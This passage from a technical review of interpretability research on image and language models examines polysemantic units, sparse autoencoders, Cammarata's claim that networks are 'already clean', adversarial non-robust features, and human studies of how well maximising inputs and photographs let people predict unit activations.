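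PURE leaves the network unchanged. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewrites the weights to split one channel into several. In the example, one copy of the unit would keep the weights from eyes and whiskers, and the other would keep those from wheels and windows. Each copy can then have its own maximising input. Hesse and colleagues present the method for polysemantic channels whose concepts produce distinct patterns in the layer below.

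The split is not always exact, so the edited network can differ from the one being explained. Suppose the original unit subtracts 2 from its total before replacing negative values with zero. A cat gives 5 − 2 = 3 in both the original unit and the cat copy. But a photograph with weak evidence of both an animal and a vehicle, 1.5 from eyes and 1.5 from wheels, gives 3 − 2 = 1 in the original and zero in each copy, because 1.5 − 2 is negative.

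Grouping also has the same weakness as the clusters in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, because an algorithm that has to find two groups will find two, whether or not they are meaningfully different. The groups are meaningful only if they rely on different lower units. If a single lower unit supplied most of the activation for both cats and cars, the two triggers would have something in common.

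### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in all the units of a layer at once. It computes a long list of feature values f from the activations a, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list:

f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

The autoencoder learns the weights W and constants b. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σfᵢ, which penalises reconstruction errors and large feature values. The list of features usually has many more entries than the layer has units, but the penalty on feature values keeps most of them at zero for any one image.

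For the layer of four units above, a successful autoencoder would learn six features, one for each row of the table. It would represent a cat with one active feature instead of two active units. It still could not determine what the image contains when all four units are active, because a car and a clock, a cat and a church, or a tent and a boat would all fit, with two active features each.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic units into features with a more consistent meaning. They also revealed curve detectors for orientations missing from the family of curve units that earlier researchers had catalogued. Because the new detectors fill gaps in a known pattern, they are more convincing than features that merely look tidy.

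In 2025, Pach, Karthik and colleagues tested autoencoders on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. Autoencoder features scored much higher than the original units, especially when the autoencoder had many features and few were active at a time.

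A separate image model supplies the similarities for this score, so that model affects what counts as a single meaning. A unit that responds to one simple shape in foxes, flames and cars would get a low score because the photographs look different overall. Longer lists of features can also raise the score by dividing "dog" into breeds and poses rather than by separating unrelated things. TEXTER's results on convolutional networks showed that an autoencoder is not always an improvement.

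### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata withdrew the idea of polysemantic units, which he had helped to establish as a co-author of *Zoom In*. Cammarata, who now works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples and that networks do not pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study units directly, without first using a second network to untangle them.

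Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes Cammarata's current view that unit 55 detects a V shape. The pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces are at the other end of its range, which Cammarata calls the negative pole.

On this account, the earlier maximising inputs misled people because ImageNet contains many photographs of cats and dogs, so the optimiser tends to add whiskers and fur, which viewers mistook for the feature itself. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularisers to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked for the inputs that lower the unit's total most.

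The negative pole calls for some caution because InceptionV1 replaces negative totals with zero. A ball and a blank wall can both leave the unit at zero, in which case its output doesn't distinguish them for later layers. Round shapes may show what the unit's weights are tuned to, but the unit cannot pass that information on.

The evidence from flames and water jets is stronger, because superposition gives no reason to expect a unit for cats and cars to respond to them. A more direct test would keep the V shape fixed while adding or removing whiskers, then keep the whiskers while changing the outline. If the whiskers made no difference, Olah and colleagues would have named an artefact. If both mattered, the unit would respond to a common shape and to some separate triggers.

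Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car unit feeds dog units. *Zoom In* gave only this one example of superposition, and to his knowledge nobody has since published another with the right structure. Superposition requires later units to recover "car" from the combination, but he found none that do. According to Leiphone, the team traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections, and concluded that the supposed dog units detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Many photographs show cars and dogs this way, and the signal goes on to the circuits for both.

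Two experiments on retrained networks test whether a shortage of units causes unrelated features to share them. In one, reported by Leiphone, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Such sharing should have made the ten units incoherent, but each had a readable, though broader, meaning. For example, a single unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

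This result is less decisive than it looks. Superposition works for features that seldom occur together, but almost every photograph contains curves, edges and circles. The theory therefore predicts that features will share neurons least in the kind of layer that Cammarata compressed. A late layer, with detectors for rare objects, would be a harder test.

The other experiment examined late layers after changing the network. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no units that people could easily interpret. Cammarata modernised the architecture, keeping the network size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for particular cars.

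The figure of 99–100% applies to the modernised network. Cammarata says that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, which he blames on faults in its design. Anyone explaining a decision by an older classifier therefore still faces units that are hard to name. Even when a unit is judged "easy to interpret", its description can fail to predict how it responds to new images.

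Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation" to explain the units that still seem to have several meanings. In this process, a unit starts with one trigger and, as training goes on, comes to respond to related ones, and then to others related to those. In his example from a language model, a unit for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the unit's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

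This explanation is plausible, but it could account for almost any pair of triggers, because some chain of resemblances connects almost any two things. Leiphone's example runs from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and then broccoli. The only way to test the claim is to record the unit during training and check whether it acquired its triggers in that order. Even if it did, the trained unit still responds to both flowers and broccoli, so its name has to cover both.

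### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns what the essay implies for large language models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability.

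Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the news was good but not a full solution, and that it remained an open question how much combinations of units matter.

Hilton's figure measures something different from Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, so the two need not conflict. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Someone could correctly label every neuron without understanding how the network works. Cammarata warns that his percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing, and he advises against relying on any one score.

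*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 23 open language models. It builds on a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that one language model predicts text almost as well when it keeps only its most active units. For each of the 23 models, inneratom-ai measured how many units had to stay active for each word or word fragment to keep prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%.

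In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many units. The number also rose with size in the three other families of the same basic design. These results show that an explanation can be far too long for a person to read even if it is built from readable units. They do not test whether the units are individually readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

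Some later evidence supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what units in language models add to the output, as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The unit promotes the word "John" for both of these seemingly unrelated inputs, since the program is called John the Ripper. Maximising inputs would not have revealed this connection, because they show only what activates a unit.

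In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire studies but points out that one early aim of interpretability research was to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations that nobody had yet tested. A name given to a feature based on familiar inputs may not fit in such situations. The same concern applies to an image classifier unit that looks like a clean fur detector on ImageNet.

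If Cammarata is right about unit 55, the mismatch with human concepts shrinks but does not disappear. People have a concept of a V shape, but they would rarely give it as a reason for calling something a cat, and they would have trouble seeing what a fireboat and a fox have in common until someone pointed it out.

### Features that predict the label but that people cannot see

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers rely on useful patterns too faint for people to notice. This would explain why a tiny change to a photograph can change its label. The change would replace real evidence for one class with real evidence for another, which the network uses but people don't.

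Their definitions are for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature f(x) is a number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst possible small change δ to every image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an adversary can make it unreliable with small changes to the image. Suppose a feature for the shape of the head gives +2 for dogs and −2 for cats, while a faint texture gives +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. Both predict the label perfectly on ordinary photographs. If the adversary can shift either value by up to 0.1, the head shape still gives at least 1.9 for a dog, but the texture can drop to −0.05, its usual value for a cat.

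To test whether classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each image, chose another class at random, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

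In a stricter version of the experiment, the new class depended on the old one. For example, all the dog images might be labelled "horse". The visible shape of a dog then predicts "horse" throughout training, so a network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs wrongly, and only the faint patterns would lead it to the right answer.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
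|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet combines some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. Both altered sets gave results far above chance, even in the version where the visible shapes suggested the wrong answer. The faint patterns must therefore carry information about real photographs.

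Responses to the paper narrowed its conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the version with random classes, which may have raised its score, but he found no comparable leakage in the stricter version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So while some small changes exploit real features, others exploit only faults in one network.

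Regularisers tend to remove patterns that don't match human concepts, so a maximising input that clearly shows an animal may leave out part of the evidence the network uses. The explanation then matches human concepts better than the network's features do.

### More recognisable images from robust networks

One response is to train networks that cannot rely on non-robust features. In adversarial training, the computer first finds the small change to each training image that increases the network's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

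min_θ E[ max_δ loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and ε limits the size of the change. A feature that such a change can reverse no longer helps the network, so training favours features that are robust to it.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined networks of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, also from 2019. Gradient ascent on a single unit produced recognisable patterns without the penalties or learned generators that ordinary networks need. Without a regulariser, the patterns' natural appearance must have come from the network, which removes much of the doubt about which parts of the picture to trust.

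Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy. Among the ImageNet models that this group released, an ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of validation images correctly, compared with 57.9% for one with strong adversarial training. The two networks also use different features, so a clear image from the robust network explains only that network. Using it to explain an ordinary classifier would reintroduce the mistake that the method avoids. Robust training is therefore an option for someone who can choose which network to deploy, but it cannot help explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made.

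### Discoveries or artefacts

Removing a feature because people cannot see it may discard something real. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that non-robust features can predict labels, but argues that this does not settle whether they are properties of the world or arise from how networks process images.

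Buckner compares non-robust features to artefacts in scientific instruments, such as lens flare in a photograph, which results from the way light interacts with the lens. Mistaking the flare for an object in front of the camera leads to false conclusions, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. A non-robust feature could similarly be a regular product of the network's processing that carries information about the image under certain conditions.

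This is an old problem in philosophy. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", yet only "green" seems a sensible basis for predictions. Past success cannot explain the difference, because predictions based on either word would have been equally accurate. Similarly, high accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source as the training photographs cannot show whether a strange feature is a sensible basis for predictions.

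A mismatch with human concepts is therefore not enough reason to reject a feature. Physicians and physicists rely on many patterns that nobody could see before they had the right instruments. But the feature needs support from outside the network, such as an explanation of what produces the pattern and where it stops working. Buckner's argument sets this standard but doesn't provide the explanation for any particular feature, so researchers still have to find it themselves.

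### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

In chess, people have tried to learn a network's features. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that correspond to ideas human players do not yet have.

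They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search had found a much better continuation than the alternative. For each, they recorded the activations z⁺ along the better line of play and z⁻ along the worse one, then looked for a direction v that separates them while using as few units as possible:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Many directions satisfy such conditions by accident, so the team applied two filters. To check that a direction was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, and kept the direction only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same type. To check that it was new, they compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games, and kept directions that the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better.

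Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the selected positions, saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study is small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. It also selected concepts that another network could learn quickly, so it gives little evidence about the directions that failed the filters. But it provides evidence that people can sometimes understand a feature that has no name. The grandmasters learned without definitions, from positions that strongly activated a direction and the moves that AlphaZero would play.

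These positions are closer to dataset examples than to maximising inputs, and the participants were among the best players in the world. New concepts are also unusually easy to check in chess, because a player can follow the recommended moves and see whether the position improves. But a radiologist who sees an unfamiliar texture in a maximising input would need evidence about patients to learn whether the texture is a sign of disease.

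## How well people predict a network from the images

If a maximising input conveys what a unit detects, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. Researchers can test this by showing people a unit's maximising inputs and counting how often they predict its responses correctly. People don't have to name the feature, so the test also works for features they can recognise but not describe. Researchers can also have people make the same predictions from dataset examples, or without seeing any images, and compare the results.

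### A trial with two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the trial that later studies adapted. They used InceptionV1 and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. For one channel, the procedure is:

1. Shrink and crop every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, run it through the network, average the channel's activation over all positions, and rank the photographs by this average.
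2. Take one photograph from near the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. These are the two query images.
3. Prepare nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. In the natural condition, these are other photographs from the two ends of the ranking. In the synthetic condition, they come from the 2017 recipe, run once to maximise the activation and once to minimise it, with the diversity term switched on.
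4. Put the weak references on one side of the screen, the strong ones on the other and the queries in the middle. Ask which query also activates the unit strongly.
5. Let the participant answer without a time limit by clicking a confidence level from 1 to 3 next to the chosen query, then show the correct answer.

Lay participants got a simpler explanation, in which the strong references were a computer program's "favorite images" and the task was to find another one. In a few catch trials, one query was a copy of a reference, to check whether people were paying attention.

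In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 units, 36 selected at random and nine that looked especially easy to interpret. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no references. Photographs also made them more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they did better.

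A second experiment varied the number of references, and Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the comparison online:

| Experiment | People | Units | Synthetic references | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 45 | 82% | 92% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 23 | 80 | 72% | 91% |
| Second, one strong reference only | 23 | 80 | 64% | 73% |
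| Online repeat, nine strong and nine weak references | 260 | 9 | 65% | 84% |

Photographs did better every time, including on the units that looked easiest to interpret. The results for synthetic images also varied more between experiments.

Accuracy in a two-choice task overstates how often people know the answer, because guesses are right half the time. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of 82% means that they knew it in 64% of trials, and 92% means that they knew it in 84%. By the same calculation, people in the online repeat knew the answer in 30% of trials with synthetic images and 68% with photographs.

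One objection is that the comparison favours photographs, because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. That is reasonable for explaining decisions about photographs, but it does not address the main argument for synthetic images, that they separate what causes a feature to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause.

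### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A person can succeed in the two-photograph trial without knowing what causes the activation. If a unit responds to eyes, someone who wrongly believes that it responds to whole dog faces will still pick the photograph of the dog. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention, because someone who knows which part of a photograph activates a unit should know how the activation changes when that part disappears.

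For each trial, the computer took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. It tried every position and kept the two versions that activated the unit least and most. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit, then chose which of the two versions activated it more. If the photograph showed a dog, the right answer might be the version with the square over the flank for a unit that responds to eyes, or the one with the square over the face for a unit that responds to fur.

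Five groups of 50 online participants judged the same 18 units, each group with different reference images or none. The group with synthetic images was right 68% of the time. The groups with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch scored 66–67%. The group with no references scored 60%, significantly lower than the other four. The synthetic images did not help significantly more than the other kinds of reference.

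People could beat 50% without reference images because some positions are more likely to matter, whatever the unit. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time, as is always choosing the version in which the square hides the less varied region. People were right 60% of the time without references and 68% with synthetic images. If those with synthetic images either knew the answer or did as well as people without references, they knew it in only about one trial in five (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68).

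This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a better understanding of causes than photographs do. It is weaker evidence about what information the images contain. The square is 40% as wide as the photograph, so it will often cover an eye and much of the surrounding face. In those cases, the test can't distinguish people who know that the eye matters from people who think the whole face does. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. Accuracy also tended to be lower in trials where the two squares had similar effects on the activation.

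### Larger and more accurate networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there were two reasons to think newer networks might have units that are easier to predict. A larger network has more units, so it has less need to represent several features with one unit. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph trial on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets had between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each unit.

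With photographs as references, people were right around 80% of the time for all nine networks. No network was easier to predict than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, did not predict how well people did with photographs. With synthetic references, people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks.

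The settings for making synthetic images could have caused part of that decline, because researchers had tuned them for InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reduced this problem by running each unit's search until progress slowed, with the strongest diversity term that still produced images at least as activating as the best photographs. They left out synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound method for making them.

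Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network in the comparison. They helped far more even for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the kind of network whose units give recognisable images without a regulariser. Synthetic images for this network did help significantly more than those for an ordinary ResNet-50, which supports the idea that robust training makes the images clearer.

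The most serious finding is that people do much worse when the queries are less extreme than in the ordinary trial, which takes them from the two ends of the ranking. The researchers tested this for a ResNet-50 and for another trained on the 400 million images. Even at the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references. With synthetic images, which they tested on less extreme queries only for the ordinary ResNet-50, it fell close to chance.

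The harder version would be unfair if moderate activations had a different cause from extreme ones. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme values. This does not rule out different causes, since two triggers can produce overlapping activations. Either way, a person who understands only the extremes cannot explain most decisions, because most photographs activate most units moderately. Success at the extremes also did not carry over reliably, since some of the units that people predicted best in the easy version were among the harder ones in the harder version.

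### An automated score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in one network, InceptionV1, would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that chooses by visual similarity. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained partly on human similarity judgements to rate how alike two images look.

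For a query q, the program averages its similarity to the strong references E⁺ and subtracts its average similarity to the weak references E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It does this for the query that activates the unit strongly, q⁺, and for the one that does not, q⁻. The probability that it chooses correctly is then:

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The constant α sets how far a given difference moves the probability p from 50%. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.4 and −0.1, which are 0.5 apart, so with α = 4 the probability is σ(4 × 0.5) = σ(2), or 88%. The Machine Interpretability Score of a unit is the average of p over 20 trials.

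The score closely matched human accuracy in the earlier results, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. The second figure is about as high as it could be, because about 30 human answers per unit give only a rough estimate of that unit's true difficulty. The researchers also used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest new units in each of two networks, then tested 236 people on them. Human accuracy was highest on the units the score ranked easiest and lowest on those it ranked hardest.

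They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. Much of what researchers believe about maximising inputs comes from InceptionV1, which is therefore an unusually favourable example. More accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Similarly, a ResNet-50's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

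In the main results, which use dataset examples as references, the score measures how consistently the photographs that most strongly activate a unit resemble one another, which is narrower than its name suggests. A unit that detects eyes could score highly because all its photographs show dogs, even though the calculation doesn't identify the eyes. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes an untrained network as a control in a similar experiment, in which people match groups of 24 photographs that drive a channel high or low. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much of a score reflects what the network has learned.

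An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Pach and colleagues, however, measured large gains on CLIP, so the benefit of autoencoders may depend on the network or on how researchers score similarity.

### Newer kinds of image

The early experiments all used the 2017 recipe, so they cannot rule out that better synthetic images would do as well as photographs. Later methods have improved results somewhat. In the test by Fel and colleagues, for example, MACO images helped people significantly but images from the 2017 recipe did not.

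In the similar test by Görgün and colleagues, people were about six percentage points more accurate on units inside ResNet50 with VITAL than with MACO. They were also more confident, averaging 2.43 out of 3 against 2.14. For whole classes, accuracy was 100% with both VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method, so the task was too easy to separate the best methods.

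These results are encouraging but cover only nine inner units and four classes. Each inner unit accounts for about 11% of the answers, so a single unit could produce the whole lead over MACO. The study also had no group that saw photographs. Its 95% for VITAL can't be compared with the 92% that Borowski and colleagues found for photographs, because the network, units and queries were different. It is therefore still unknown whether VITAL images help people more than the dataset examples that guide their construction. In the larger questionnaire by Görgün and colleagues, participants also rated how well an image matched photographs that activate a unit. These ratings measure whether an image is recognisable, and VITAL already pushes its images towards those photographs.

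### Correct answers by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with many of these experiments. A participant can solve the two-photograph trial by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the weak references all look like one query, the other must be the answer, even if the participant has no idea what it shares with the strong references.

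To measure this, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, with 46. The 2023 comparison had reported 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Measuring from the new baselines reverses that ranking, because the ResNet gains 23 points and the transformer about 26.

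The finding weakens comparisons between networks more than comparisons between kinds of image. People who saw synthetic references could also use elimination, and they still did worse than people who saw photographs for the same units. But part of this advantage may come from the weak references, since it is easier to match a photograph to other photographs than to a synthetic image that minimises the activation. The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues also included trials with strong references only, and people still did better with photographs, so elimination can't explain the whole difference.

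Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two open tasks. Participants saw a MACO image for a feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps of where it was active in each. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Each feature came from a sparse autoencoder on one of six vision transformers and was among the three most important for that network's label on at least one photograph. The analysis covered 377 participants and about 13,400 answers.

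The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. It is 100 at the most active point, 50 at a point of average activity and 0 at the least active. The team also compared people's descriptions of the same feature, where a higher number means that their meanings were closer:

| Network | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
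| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about the DINOv2 network, even though they located its features least accurately and agreed on them least. Feeling confident about an image is therefore a poor guide to whether one has understood it.

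Features that were active in a small area were much easier to locate and describe than diffuse ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between concentration and click score across the networks. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's accuracy is unrelated to its interpretability, but their data do not establish this. They found a correlation of −0.48 between ImageNet accuracy and click scores, close to the figure from the 835 networks. With only six networks, a correlation of this size is not statistically significant, but that does not show there is no relationship.

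Participants can't answer the open tasks by elimination, but these tasks have other limits. The heatmaps are estimates, although the order of the networks stayed broadly the same when the team computed the heatmaps with another method. Every participant saw the MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, so the results don't isolate the synthetic image's contribution.

### Would trained researchers do better?

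Most participants were unfamiliar with the network, while researchers who use maximising inputs look at them every day. There is little evidence that this experience helps with these tasks. Ten experts and 13 lay people did equally well in the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues. In the test with covered photographs, the two lead researchers did all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

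However, neither comparison reproduces how researchers work. Online participants spent between four and nine seconds on a typical trial with covered photographs. A researcher may study one unit for hours, form a hypothesis and test it on new images, as the experts did in the evaluation of MAIA. The experiments measure what people learn from looking at the images, which is less than they could learn by using them as a starting point for such tests.

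The tasks are also narrow. Most test one unit at a time, so they don't show whether people can predict a label that depends on hundreds of units, or notice that a classifier relies on the wrong thing. They also provide little evidence about whether people can predict what suppresses a unit. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes a test in which 48 participants had to pick out the image that inhibits a feature, given only images that excite it.

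### Photographs that break the usual pattern

Photographs did better in these comparisons, but the queries came from the same collection as the reference images, which hides the main weakness of photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly would probably all show birds. A participant who concludes that the unit detects birds will be right nearly every time on ImageNet, where nearly every photograph with many feathers shows a bird, but would be wrong about a feather boa or a plucked chicken.

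Synthetic images should have their greatest advantage over photographs on such inputs. The covered photographs tested this only in part. A stronger test would give one group photographs of birds and another group synthetic images of feathers, then ask both about the boa and the chicken. *Feature Accentuation* came closest to this test by choosing queries that looked unlike the unit's strongest photograph. On those queries, the synthetic image beat the photograph only slightly.

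## Whether the images reflect how the network treats ordinary inputs

The feather example depends on the maximising input showing something that also activates the unit in photographs. This may not be true, because the unit may respond to the synthetic image through activity in earlier layers that contributes little to its response to photographs. If so, even a clear image would be a poor guide to the network's decisions about ordinary inputs.

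### Images the network never meets

An image is most obviously extreme when it produces an activation that no photograph reaches. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity, and acknowledges that the search finds patterns beyond anything in natural stimuli. Conclusions about what a brain region encodes may therefore be based on quirks of the network.

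For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, repeated searches consistently produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends running several searches and choosing a representative image by eye. Choosing by eye gives a clearer picture, but it also favours what the researcher expected to see.

An image can be unusual even if its activation is not, because the most probable image can differ from a typical one, as Zhou and colleagues described. Suppose the 150,528 values in an image varied independently around grey, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image would be plain grey, but almost every image drawn at random would be coloured static, at a distance of about 388 (√150,528) from plain grey. Photographs do not look like static, but distributions over so many values often have a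 similar gap between the most probable image and a typical one.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure whether a network processes synthetic images as it does ordinary ones. Photographs of aeroplanes share features such as wings, so they should activate some of the same units. A synthetic image of an aeroplane that is processed in the same way should activate those units too, in the middle of the network as well as at the end.

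They tested images of whole classes, because each unit in the last layer has a known meaning. The procedure was:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten images for each with the 2017 recipe.
2. Run these images and real photographs through InceptionV1, leaving out photographs that the network mislabels.
3. In each of 138 layers and sub-layers, measure how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class (s_same), for two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class (s_syn).
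4. Scale the result for the synthetic images:

score = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team used a sample.

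The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size, so high activations alone do not lower the score. If a photograph activates four units at 5, 3, 1 and 0, a synthetic image that activates them at 50, 30, 10 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the order is the same. A synthetic image that activates them at 0, 30, 10 and 50 has a correlation of −0.8.

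The score stayed close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the activations for cat photographs were as similar to those for pizza photographs as to those for synthetic cat images. The score rose in the last third, and two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes photographs, and suggested that this may be why people predict activations better from photographs.

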